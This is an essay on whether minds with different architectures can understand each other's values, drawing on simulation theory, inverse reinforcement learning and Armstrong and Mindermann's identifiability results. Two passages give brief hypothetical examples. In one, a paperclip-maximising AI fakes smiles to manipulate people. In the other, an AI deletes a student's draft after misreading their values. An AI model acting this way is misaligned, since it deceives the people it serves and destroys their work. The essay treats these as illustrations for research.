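# Shared Cognition and the Difficulty of Understanding Another Mind's Values

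## What it means to understand another mind's values

People routinely predict what others want, as pet owners do for their animals and AI systems do for their users. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much success depends on the two minds being similar. Some hold that a mind can model another's values more easily when the two think alike, because it can use its own thinking as the model. Others agree that similarity helps, but deny that only a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, could understand the values of a mind that thinks differently from its own.

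Suppose a river is about to flood Ruth's house while she is away. Her brother is loading the car and has to guess what she would most hate to lose. He leaves her new laptop and takes a tin of recipe cards in their mother's handwriting. Ruth tells him over the phone to bring the dog's old blanket, because the dog would miss it but not its expensive bed. A language model (an AI system trained to predict text) with access to several years of Ruth's email also ranks the recipe cards first. All three guesses are right. The brother shares a species and a childhood with Ruth, Ruth shares much less with the dog, and the model shares no biology with Ruth, though it learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

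A mind's values are what it wants or cares about, and they show in how it ranks outcomes, including ones it has never faced. Ruth, for example, had never had to choose between the laptop and the cards. Understanding a mind's values means being able to predict that ranking, though not necessarily sharing it or serving it. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree, and one can in principle score it by asking an observer which outcome in each of many pairs the other mind would prefer, then counting how often the answer matches that mind's real preference. Blind guessing gets about half of them right.

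The standard for understanding another mind's values is always that mind's own ranking, in its own terms. In a chapter that imagines humans who serve ants, Conitzer asks what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", rather than what a human would consider good care of ants.

### Predicting, explaining and going on to new cases

Understanding another mind's values can mean predicting its choices, stating the values behind them, or judging new cases as it would. Someone can do the first without the other two. Suppose Ruth correctly predicts every night that her dog will choose its blanket over the bed. She thinks the dog is attached to the blanket because it has had it since it was a puppy, but the dog actually wants the smell. Her predictions can be correct for years while her explanation is wrong, and the error only becomes apparent when someone washes the blanket and the dog walks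 past it.

Someone can also predict another person's choice without being able to explain it. Suppose an archive offers Ruth perfect scans of the recipe cards in exchange for the originals. Her brother knows at once that she will refuse, though he may be unable to say which principle he is applying. People usually want the explanation as well as the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* credits the philosopher Dan Zahavi with distinguishing what others think and feel from why they do and what it means to them. But the definition of understanding given above relies on new cases, since an observer that only extrapolates habits can do well until the circumstances change.

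Philosophers disagree about whether someone who doesn't share a community's values can apply its value terms to new cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, John McDowell held that a person wholly outside the sexual morality that gives the word "chaste" its point could not anticipate what insiders would call chaste next, because no neutral description picks out exactly the things they group together. Bernard Williams required only that an anthropologist "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word, without necessarily accepting it. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that many ordinary, non-evaluative words also apply to collections of things that nobody can mark out without using the word itself. If Väyrynen is right, McDowell's outsider faces the general difficulty of learning an unfamiliar concept, which people regularly overcome, and no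 additional barrier specific to values.

Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, gives a reason to expect an observer to have particular trouble with new cases when it is built differently from the mind it is trying to understand. A goal or concept has its implications only because of the rest of the mind around it. Two people for whom a coffee cup means much the same thing share enough of that context to follow each other's reasoning about cups into situations neither has seen. An observer without that context has only a familiarity with the other mind's behaviour and some shallow generalisations from it, which break when the other mind starts applying its goals in a new kind of situation. No experiments support the argument, and Benson-Tilsen allows that it might all be incorrect. It predicts that observers unlike the mind they are observing should look competent in familiar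 situations but fail in new ones.

### Understanding without sharing, caring or feeling

A swindler who knows exactly which heirloom Ruth would pay most to recover understands her values very well. He need not share them, which would mean ranking outcomes as she does, and he does not care about them, because he gives her ranking no weight in what he does. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) states the general principle for artificial minds, that an agent can have any desires, no matter how much it knows. The distinction between understanding values and caring about them also underlies the dispute in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* over whether AI systems that know human values also care about them.

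Knowing what another mind's experience is like is a further kind of understanding. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that a person can form only a sketchy idea of what perceiving by sonar is like, because taking up another being's point of view requires being sufficiently similar to that being. He also allowed that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will, so his argument leaves open whether a person could predict which of two roosts a bat would choose.

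### The two claims

A mind's cognitive architecture is its lasting organisation, which consists of its representations, emotions, learning rules and ways of planning. The dispute reduces to two claims.

- **The similarity claim:** other things being equal, the more alike the cognitive architectures of two minds are, the more easily one can come to understand the other's values, because it can use its own workings as the model.
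- **The hardness claim:** when two architectures differ enough, understanding the other's values is superintelligence-hard, meaning that only a mind far more capable than any human can do it.

According to the similarity claim, similar minds have an advantage in understanding each other's values because they can use empathic inference, in which an observer puts its own mind into a state like the other's and reads off the result. A measured advantage would support the comparison between similar and dissimilar minds, but it could have a cause other than empathic inference.

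"Easier" can mean three things here. It can mean needing less data, since Ruth's brother may need to see only a few of her choices where a stranger needs hundreds. It can mean needing less computation, if he already has a working mechanism of the right kind in his head and a differently built observer has to construct one and then run it. It can also mean starting from better assumptions. An observer's prior is what it assumes about possible minds before seeing any evidence, and people tend to start by assuming that others are put together as they are. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from the philosophy of language, turns this tendency into advice. According to a summary from Lander University, an interpreter should at first assume that the other's beliefs relate to reality much as the interpreter's own do. This assumption makes understanding much easier when it is true, but when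 it is false, more data and a faster computer may not help, because the observer can keep interpreting new observations in light of the mistake.

The hardness claim is much stronger than "harder" in any of these senses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer built like Ruth needs to see ten of her choices to predict 90% of new ones correctly, and that an observer with a quite different architecture needs ten thousand. The similarity claim would then be true by a factor of a thousand, but the hardness claim would be false, because a patient research team can collect ten thousand observations and an ordinary computer program can learn from them. For the hardness claim to be true, the accuracy of every observer with human-level ability but a different architecture from Ruth's would have to level off too low or rise too slowly to be useful, and a far more capable mind would have to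 get past that limit.

So one can consistently accept the similarity claim and reject the hardness claim, but one can't really do the reverse. Humans understand one another to some extent without being superintelligent. If a large enough difference in architecture made that same level of understanding superintelligence-hard, similarity would have to help, at least when the difference is extreme.

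Writers who take architecture seriously do not always think it decisive. Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, describes human empathy as critically dependent on quirks of human architecture. His frequent co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, calls empathy a human way of predicting other minds, but not the only possible one. The two positions are compatible, but they leave open how much intelligence the other ways require, which is what the hardness claim is about.

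The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah came closer to that question when they argued about an imagined human, Alice, who tries to help an alien. In the comments under Armstrong's *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Shah expected Alice to make some mistakes, but thought she could learn how the alien's mind works and should act very conservatively until she had. Armstrong thought that if the being were alien enough, she would just be projecting human assumptions onto its words and actions. He later gave two versions of this worry in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*. In the strong version, Alice could not learn the alien's mind even with infinite time and total rationality. In the weaker version, a smart and motivated Alice with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time. Neither is quite the hardness claim, because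 if the strong version is true, a superintelligence would fail too, and the weaker version leaves open whether a much greater intelligence would succeed.

### Four ways of being alike

Two minds can resemble each other in architecture, in the concepts they have learned, in upbringing and in values. Writers often offer evidence about one of these as if it were evidence about another. Ruth makes a convenient fixed point:

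| Ruth compared with | Architecture | Learned concepts | Upbringing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her brother | nearly the same | mostly the same | the same | much overlap |
| a woman from a distant culture | nearly the same | partly the same | different | some overlap |
| her dog | different, with common mammalian parts | few in common | same house, very different treatment | food, warmth, company |
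| the language model | very different | many in common | none; training on human text | disputed |

Her brother's success with the recipe cards therefore proves very little about architecture. He may have remembered their mother's kitchen, or he may have taken what he himself would hate to lose, which works as long as he and Ruth want the same things. A test has to include cases where the observer and the observed want different things. Such cases are common. Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* gives the everyday example of two people with different opinions about tofu and feta.

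McDowell's outsider belongs in the table's second row. An anthropologist puzzled by "chaste" has the same kind of brain as the people she studies and lacks only their concepts and upbringing, so her difficulties don't show what a difference in architecture would do. Most comparisons among people have this limitation. Comparisons with language models have roughly the opposite limitation. The models' architecture differs from ours, but Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training on a vast amount of human content plausibly gives them many quite human-like representations. If a language model predicts Ruth well, then predicting her doesn't require a human architecture. It may still require human concepts, and a mind that had neither might do much worse.

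### What would count for and against each claim

The cleanest test of the similarity claim would hold the observers' data and general ability fixed, vary only how similar their architectures are to the other mind's, and score their predictions on questions where their own preferences differ from that mind's. The claim gains support if the more similar observers score higher, or reach the same score with less data, and loses support if they have no advantage or if it disappears once the observers are matched on concepts and upbringing. Showing that the advantage comes from using one's own mind as the model would take further evidence, such as errors that lean towards the observer's own preferences.

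The hardness claim is easier to refute than to confirm. A single observer with a very different architecture and no more than human ability would refute it, for that degree of difference, by judging new cases about as well as similar observers do. A defender can always reply that the two minds were not different enough, so the claim has little content until someone specifies how different they must be. Failures are weaker evidence, because more data or a better method might still succeed. A commenter on Armstrong's post cited humpback whales, whose songs people have studied for decades without really knowing what they mean, but deciphering a song is a different task from predicting what a whale would prefer. Full confirmation would also require a far more capable mind to succeed at the same task, and nobody can yet test that for whales or aliens.

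Both tests need a pass mark below perfection, because people do not reach perfection with each other. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested starting from how well a person predicts a best friend, and then a randomly chosen stranger from another culture and generation, and treating that as an upper bound on what to expect with aliens. This may be too strict as an upper bound, since a machine with enough data might predict a person better than the person's friends do, but it is a reasonable, measurable pass mark.

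## Using one's own mind as a model of another

The similarity claim needs a mechanism by which a mind can use its own workings to model someone else's. Yudkowsky proposed one in two essays, from 2008 and 2009. In the earlier essay, Read the Sequences' *Humans in Funny Suits*, he starts from evolution. Human ancestors caught and tamed animals, but the only minds they had to model in detail were those of other humans. Those minds were alike, because in a sexually reproducing species the complex parts that come from two parents have to fit together. An easy method of prediction could therefore evolve, which was to imagine oneself in the other person's place and ask what one would do.

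The rest of the argument is about complexity. Some of its steps come from the later essay, Read the Sequences' *Sympathetic Minds*.

1. A human brain is an extremely complicated physical system, and nobody predicts a friend by working out what each of her neurons will do.
2. Nobody could predict her from a theory of brains built from scratch either, in the way that physicists built a theory of gravity. Brains are so complex that people would not come up with good hypotheses about them within their lifetimes.
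3. Everyone does, however, have a brain that closely resembles the friend's. A person can push it into a similar state by imagining her beliefs and feelings, and can then use its response as a hypothesis about hers.
4. People therefore predict one another by imitation, without understanding how either brain works.
5. Imitation fails on a mind that is just as complex but unlike a human one, so such a mind would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel.

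Yudkowsky calls this kind of imitation empathic inference. It doesn't assume that everyone wants or believes the same things. In his example, someone is furious with you and believes you are "godless scum". You can predict that this person will try to hurt you, because you would want to do the same if you had that belief and anger. The anger and the belief are the other person's, but you both share the part of your cognitive architecture that turns them into actions. In *Empathic Inference*, Fabiano points out that this method takes far less work than calculating a brain's behaviour from its physics, but reveals nothing about the mechanisms underneath.

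This method relies on machinery that both minds share, so it fails where that machinery is missing. A person can read about an alien that grew up in four spatial dimensions, but she can't reconfigure her visual cortex to see as it does, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of emotions she has never felt. He imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers, with no idea why anyone would seek out the experience. The alien could notice that humans pay to see these films and predict that they will pay again. It would have much more trouble judging whether people would find a new script funny, and new cases like that are the real test of understanding values.

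### Yudkowsky's own limit on the argument

Yudkowsky applies the argument only to humans. A human brain can't quickly reassign its parts, so the visual cortex doesn't switch to processing sound when someone walks into a dark room. A computer program can easily shift its resources, so an AI doesn't need to force its own mind into a human-like state. It can build a separate model of the human, perhaps one that runs on quite different algorithms, and keep that model apart from its own goals. This is direct modelling, which means predicting another mind from a learned or explicit model without imitating that mind in one's own states.

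Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips but still depends on human cooperation. It models how people will probably react, does whatever will make them like it, and might display a smile because smiling works. It would understand human values without sharing any. The example counts a little against the claim that another mind's values are hard to understand, because Yudkowsky imagines the AI before it is powerful enough to get everything it wants. But he doesn't say how intelligent it would have to be, and he thinks direct modelling suits an agent that understands intelligence in the abstract. He thinks humans don't understand even their own brains that way.

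Yudkowsky also distinguishes empathy, which is a way of predicting others, from sympathy, which changes what one finds rewarding. Wincing when someone else winces is sympathy. Writers on AI disagree about whether a learning system would develop something like sympathy without an evolved mechanism for it. According to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a selfish system could come to find another agent's good or bad states rewarding or unpleasant simply because it represents them much as it represents its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that tofu and feta are similar too, yet adults' feelings about one don't affect their feelings about the other. This disagreement is about what a system would care about. It would affect the system's predictions only if the system used its own sense of reward to estimate what the other agent wants.

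### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers had been arguing about the same two methods since the 1980s. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed that people usually work out others' mental states by re-creating those states in their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces how their proposal, which Alvin Goldman also took up, became known as simulation theory. For example, a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move imagines having the opponent's goals and beliefs and sees what she would decide. She doesn't need to know general facts about how people choose, because her own mind chooses in the same way.

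According to the rival view, theory-theory, people understand minds much as they understand anything else with hidden causes, by applying general principles. One such principle is that, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children discover these principles as scientists would, by gathering evidence and revising their ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports that, on this view, most children have added the idea of a false belief to their theory by about age four. Other theory-theorists think much of the theory is innate.

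Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model aeroplane and see what it does. People who simulate one another don't have to build a model, because they can use their own minds as one.

If theory-theory is right, young children model other minds directly, so direct modelling doesn't in itself require a superintelligence. This doesn't settle the hardness claim, because children apply their theory to minds like their own, and any innate principles they start with presumably suit human minds and might be useless for other kinds of mind.

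Simulation theorists also disagree about how much simulation can explain. Heal, who calls the process co-cognition, limits it to thoughts that follow from one another for intelligible reasons. If Ruth knows that a friend wants sushi and that the friend believes a certain restaurant delivers it, Ruth can think the matter through and conclude that the friend will call the restaurant. Heal holds that simulation must have a substantial part in such understanding, and that no experiment is needed to show this, whereas Goldman treats simulation theory as an ordinary scientific hypothesis about the brain, which evidence could refute.

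After brain damage, some patients no longer perceive the left half of what is in front of them. They also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine, which suggests that imagining reuses the mechanisms of seeing. Direct evidence that imagined beliefs reuse the mechanisms of real ones is scarce, and simulation theorists rely instead on the argument that a second mechanism for the same job would be unlikely to evolve. A correct prediction also doesn't show how it was made. Someone who knew an enormous amount about vision could work out what a banana looks like to another person without reusing her own visual system.

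One attack on simulation theory, reprinted as *Folk Psychology* (2011), concluded that Gordon's and Goldman's arguments were unconvincing and that the evidence made simulation "very implausible". Most philosophers and psychologists now prefer a mixture of simulation and a theory of mind. Nichols and Stich treat the theory of mind as central and simulation as a supplement, while Heal, Goldman, and Gregory Currie with Ian Ravenscroft do the reverse. The available evidence doesn't establish how much each method contributes.

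### Predicting a colleague's anger

Suppose Ruth hears that their manager presented her colleague Daniel's analysis to the board without mentioning his name. Daniel doesn't know yet. Ruth wants to predict how angry he will be and whether he would rather have a public correction or a private apology.

Ruth begins with pretend inputs. She imagines having spent three weeks on the analysis, believing that the manager knew whose work it was, and wanting credit for it, and then lets her own mind respond. Simulation theorists call this running a process off-line, because the processes behind her real emotions and decisions operate on imagined material and produce an imagined result. Ruth feels a flicker of anger and pictures herself insisting on a public correction, but she doesn't write to the board. In Goldman's account, she next looks inward, recognises the feeling as anger, and attributes it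 to Daniel. She predicts that he will be angry and will want the correction made in public.

Gordon thinks we can simulate another person's mind without introspection. On his view, we imagine being that person, rather than imagine ourselves in their position, and then describe the world from their point of view. Peter Carruthers objects that this works at best for beliefs. We can find out whether we believe it is raining by considering the weather, but it is hard to see how considering the world would tell us what our goals or decisions are. The objection matters here because goals and decisions are much closer to values than beliefs about the weather are.

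Ruth can go wrong at the start by imagining Daniel with her own knowledge or preferences. Suppose she knows that the manager left Daniel's name out by accident and is mortified. If she doesn't set that knowledge aside when she imagines being Daniel, she will predict mild annoyance, but he will be furious. Psychologists call this error the curse of knowledge. Her preferences can mislead her too. Suppose Ruth enjoys recognition, but Daniel hates attention and would rather give up the credit than hear his name read out in a board meeting. Unless she sets her own preference aside, she will predict that he wants the outcome he would rank last.

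Even with the right inputs, Ruth will be wrong if Daniel's mind does something different with them. He may have started taking a drug that dulls his emotions. Heal argues that simulation can't help in such cases, because the drug doesn't work by giving Daniel reasons. Ruth needs information about its usual effects, so she needs some theory. (She could take the drug herself to see what happens, but that wouldn't count as simulation.) A large difference in architecture would make this kind of failure permanent, since every input would pass through processes that Ruth doesn't have.

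A person who puts herself in another's place gets an answer whether or not the other has a mind like hers, so she can't tell from the exercise alone whether it does. Fabiano gives the example of people who see a hurricane as an expression of God's wrath, and thinks people make the same mistake when they put themselves in an AI's place and conclude that it must be benevolent or malignant.

The last step can also fail. Ruth may already be irritated with the manager over her holiday dates. Some of what she feels after the exercise is then her own irritation, but she attributes all of it to Daniel.

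### Why the observer's own mind leaks in

According to simulation theorists, people start by attributing their own current mental states to others without adjustment. This often works well enough, because people who are cooperating or competing are usually in much the same situation. Adjusting for a difference takes effort, because people have to set aside their own knowledge and preferences. Goldman calls this putting them in quarantine, but they tend to affect the judgment anyway. Simulation theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others what they themselves would think or want in the same situation. Such errors are common, and simulation theorists count them as evidence for their theory.

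These errors are weaker evidence than they look, because an observer who relied on theory could make them too. If Ruth has only just met Daniel, she might sensibly start from the person she knows best, herself, and assume that he is roughly similar. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to watch how her guesses change as she learns more about him. If she only lacked information, her guesses should move towards Daniel's actual preferences. If her own preferences are leaking into her guesses, the error should persist even when she knows perfectly well that he hates attention, and it should get worse when she is tired or in a hurry.

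Leaks do no harm when the two people want the same thing, as Ruth and her brother may have done with the recipe cards, and an observer who succeeds this way may conclude that she is good at reading people. Shaun Gallagher raises a related objection to simulation theory. He argues that people differ so much in their motives and beliefs that someone who projects her own reaction onto another person learns only about herself in that situation. Defenders reply that people perceive and reason very similarly, so simulation usually succeeds on those points. The reply is reasonable, but it helps least with values, because people with nearly identical cognitive architecture can still want opposite things. An observer needs the right inputs to simulate another person's values, and having a similar brain doesn't supply them.

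### Whether imitation is the only way

Even if humans predicted one another only by imitation, that would not show that prediction requires imitation. In Yudkowsky's evolutionary account, humans have a method that depends on similarity because the minds their ancestors had to model were all similar. Those ancestors therefore faced no selection pressure for a method that works on unlike minds, so humans' lack of a ready-made one is poor evidence that none exists.

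Humans don't seem to rely on simulation alone to understand each other. Someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can conclude without imagining anything that he is happy. Simulation theorists answer that this rule has exceptions (the dollar might be lying next to Jimmy's broken piggy bank) and that people may notice them by putting themselves in Jimmy's place. On that account, people use simulation to check whether the rule applies, but they still use the rule to make some of their predictions.

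Evidence from the brain also suggests that people have more than one method of understanding others. Yudkowsky mentions mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Critics object that this activity may result from understanding the action rather than produce that understanding. Huntington's disease provides better evidence. It damages a brain mechanism that is active both when people feel disgust and when they see it in others. People with the disease have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they can see the faces well enough and know what disgust is. This is what we would expect if people normally use their own disgust to recognise it in other people's faces.

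The same patients, however, can still attribute disgust to others from visual cues other than faces. Luca Barlassina concluded in 2013 that people use both simulation and theory to recognise disgust. Losing the shared machinery impaired one way of recognising it and left another intact. But recognising disgust is far simpler than predicting how someone ranks outcomes, and most people with Huntington's had decades of ordinary disgust to learn from before they fell ill.

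Daniel Dennett thought that simulation was a disguised use of theory. If he imagined being a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on what he knew about physics. He thought that pretending to have another person's beliefs depended on theory in the same way. Heal and Goldman agreed about the bridge but not about people. They replied that someone needs a theory to imitate a very different system, but can imitate a similar one by letting her own mind run. Frank Jackson objected that she must still assume the other person is similar, and that this assumption is itself theoretical. The reply to Jackson was that the two people only have to be similar, whether or not she assumes that they are.

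Both Dennett and his opponents expect an observer to need a theory to understand a very different system, but their exchange doesn't imply that no adequate theory is available. Engineers predict the behavior of bridges well, even though bridges are very different from people. The difficulty in Yudkowsky's argument must therefore come from the system being both different from us and complex, since a different but simple system poses no special problem.

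Yudkowsky's own example of something truly alien is natural selection, an intermediate case between a bridge and a brain. It builds complex organisms without having emotions, and biologists who imagined themselves in its place made mistakes. Since the 1960s, experiments and clear mathematics have helped them largely learn to avoid this. Yudkowsky describes this as a hard fight, but ordinary human scientists succeeded by modelling natural selection directly. Their success doesn't show that direct modelling would work for an alien mind, because natural selection follows from a few principles that fit in a textbook, and an alien's brain might not.

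An observer may not need a full theory of the brain, though. Yudkowsky contrasts imitation with tracking neurons and with theorising from scratch, but there are methods in between. An observer using Dennett's intentional stance, for example, treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicts what it would then do. This gives rough predictions for a wide variety of systems, without requiring a map of the system's insides or an observer who resembles it. Rough predictions may be enough to tell which of two outcomes an agent prefers, at least in easy cases.

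Philosophers faced a similar choice in an older debate about how anyone knows that other people have minds. John Stuart Mill reasoned by analogy that because others have bodies like his and behave as he does, they probably have feelings as he does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds explains, Robert Pargetter preferred to treat minds as the best explanation of behaviour, much as electrons are the best explanation of certain experimental results. An observer who reasons this way can also infer minds in species that think and feel quite differently from her own. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone is not enough evidence, and that the observer still has to draw on her own case.

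Melnyk's objection points to the most defensible part of Yudkowsky's argument, its account of where good hypotheses come from. A person who has been angry has an excellent hypothesis about an angry colleague before collecting any data, while an observer who has never felt anger, or anything like it, has to pick that hypothesis out of a vast number of others. That would be a disadvantage for the observer, and it would make the similarity claim true in at least one sense of "easier".

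Taken literally, the estimate of "scientific lifetimes" means that the problem isn't superintelligence-hard, because human scientists could solve it if enough of them worked on it for long enough. The estimate also assumes that people have to think of the hypotheses themselves, when they could instead write a program that searches through far more possible models than any person could consider. Yudkowsky offers no experiment or calculation to show how long either approach would take.

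## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A program that searches through possible models of a mind needs a way to tell good models from bad ones. Checking whether a model predicts what the mind does is too weak a test for values. Ruth's actions depend both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and an observer who sees only her actions has to separate the two.

### Working backwards from choices

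Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate inverse reinforcement learning to the way economists infer preferences from choices, and mention that scientists have used it to study animals.

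To work backwards, the observer needs a planner, which is the process that turns an agent's values into its actions, mistakes included. The simplest planner always picks the best option. People aren't that consistent, so researchers often use a noisy planner instead:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses option a, V(a) is how much it values that option, and β measures how reliably its choices follow its values. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always picks the option it values most when β is large. If a choice has later consequences, V(a) also includes the reward the agent can expect from its later actions.

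Suppose Ruth picks tea over coffee 88% of the time. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1. According to the formula, the odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so β times the gap is about 2. Several combinations give that product:

| β | Value of tea minus value of coffee | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
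| 1 | 2 | Ruth likes tea better and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | 4 | Ruth likes tea much better but is careless |
| −1 | −2 | Ruth likes coffee better but tends to pick what she likes less |

Each row predicts 88% tea, so watching another thousand breakfasts wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

Confusing a β of 1 with a β of 0.5 is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who uses this formula with the wrong positive β, but has everything else right, still ranks all courses of action correctly, because the mistake scales every value by the same factor. The mistake can matter if Ruth is more careless at some times than at others. Suppose she has a β of 0.5 at breakfast, when she is half asleep, and a β of 1 in the afternoon, when she is alert and picks cake over biscuits 95% of the time. An observer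 who assumes a β of 1 throughout will calculate a gap of 2 for the tea and 2.9 for the cake, and wrongly conclude that she cares more about getting the cake, when the real gap for the tea is 4.

The negative β is a much more serious problem, because anyone who believed it would bring Ruth coffee. Nothing in her choices rules it out, though most people would dismiss it as absurd.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

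Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagined an observer that already knows what a person would do in every situation, which researchers call the person's policy. The observer has nothing left to learn by watching, so its only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

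The first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour. For each one, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the person's actual policy, so the pair predicts the person perfectly. An assistant that knows only Ruth's policy therefore has no safe way to help her. Whatever it does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done. Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer needs a planner for how she turns her wants into speech.

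Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing that matters. Sometimes two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in others. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse because it can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

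Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's entire policy is a million lines long. A programmer could turn it into any of these explanations by adding a few lines:

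- Ruth wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Ruth wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does at that moment, and she always succeeds.
- Ruth wants, at every moment, to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always fails.

A correct explanation must reproduce the policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a million lines. These three are therefore among the simplest explanations, even though nobody would accept them.

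The proof for the negative β is even shorter. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the true reward function, then add an instruction to the true planner to reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The result makes the same predictions as the true explanation but gives Ruth exactly the opposite values. Because the two explanations are almost the same length, we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

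The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, mainly because the true one has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But whether or not the conjecture is true, favouring short explanations does not rule out the one with the signs reversed.

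Looking inside a person's head would reveal their values only if the observer could interpret what was there. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does have it. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she used the odds or Bob's manner to decide. But the observer would first have to know which part of the program represents winning, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled. Armstrong later claimed in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm isn't enough to work out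 its rewards.

The result applies to every observer, however intelligent. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a superintelligence that predicts human behaviour perfectly and still concludes that humans are fully rational, which Armstrong says "would not be wrong". The theorem is therefore no evidence that understanding values is superintelligence-hard, because the observer lacks an assumption that extra intelligence doesn't provide. The theorem could support the similarity claim, though, if similar minds already share the right assumption.

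Ruth's values show in how she ranks outcomes, but her actions also depend on her mistakes, so an observer could predict everything she would do and still misunderstand her values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer could predict all of this and still wrongly conclude that the student wanted to be late. An AI system that attributed the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

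### The assumptions people share

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong attributes this to an "empathy module", a part of the mind that models other people's motives and lapses in rationality and is quite similar from one person to the next. When two people watch Ruth and agree that she prefers tea, they have both added the same assumptions to her behaviour, which alone would not force that conclusion. Ruth agrees with them because she uses a similar module to interpret herself. The module might work by simulation, a theory of mind, or both. The explanation requires only that it supply the missing assumptions.

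Armstrong's evidence is that the module leads people to attribute motives to things that have none, such as the weather and the stock market. He thinks people with a weaker module would make fewer of these errors but more errors about other people. He also expects that humans and aliens would misread each other's motives however much information they had. If so, sharing a module would be a large advantage of similarity. But nobody has tested the prediction about aliens, and although mistakes about the weather show that people over-apply their assumptions, they don't show that a different mind couldn't acquire those assumptions.

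People may also learn some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They use it to show that the facts don't determine judgements about rationality. The comparison also suggests that people learn part of the module from their culture, and a mind with a different architecture might be able to do the same.

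Philosophers of language faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a stranger without already knowing the stranger's language or beliefs. Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Grandy's principle of humanity is instead to expect the stranger to make the mistakes that the interpreter would make in the same position.

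When inferring someone's values, applying the principle of charity means assuming that they plan well, and applying the principle of humanity means assuming that they plan as we do. An interpreter who applied charity strictly would attribute as few mistakes as possible to the late student, and might decide that the student didn't much mind missing the deadline. Davidson himself allowed for mistakes that are easy to explain. An interpreter who applied humanity, and who had ever underestimated how long a piece of work would take, would realise that the student meant to finish on time.

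Either principle rules out the possibility that Ruth prefers coffee yet keeps choosing tea, but only the principle of humanity gives similar minds an advantage. A machine that has never been late can still assume that people mostly do what serves their goals. But if it used itself as a guide to people's mistakes, it would never expect anyone to misjudge a deadline. To use the principle of humanity, it would have to learn about human mistakes from another source.

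### How much a shared prior saves

A good prior shortens the list of possible minds an observer has to consider. Suppose an observer already knows Ruth's planner and assumes that her values match one of 8 candidate systems. An ideal yes/no question eliminates half the remaining candidates, so 3 answers identify the right one. An observer who starts with 1,024 candidates needs 10. Real answers are noisier, and if each is correct only 88% of the time, it carries a little less than half as much information. The first observer then needs at least about 6 answers, and the second at least about 21.

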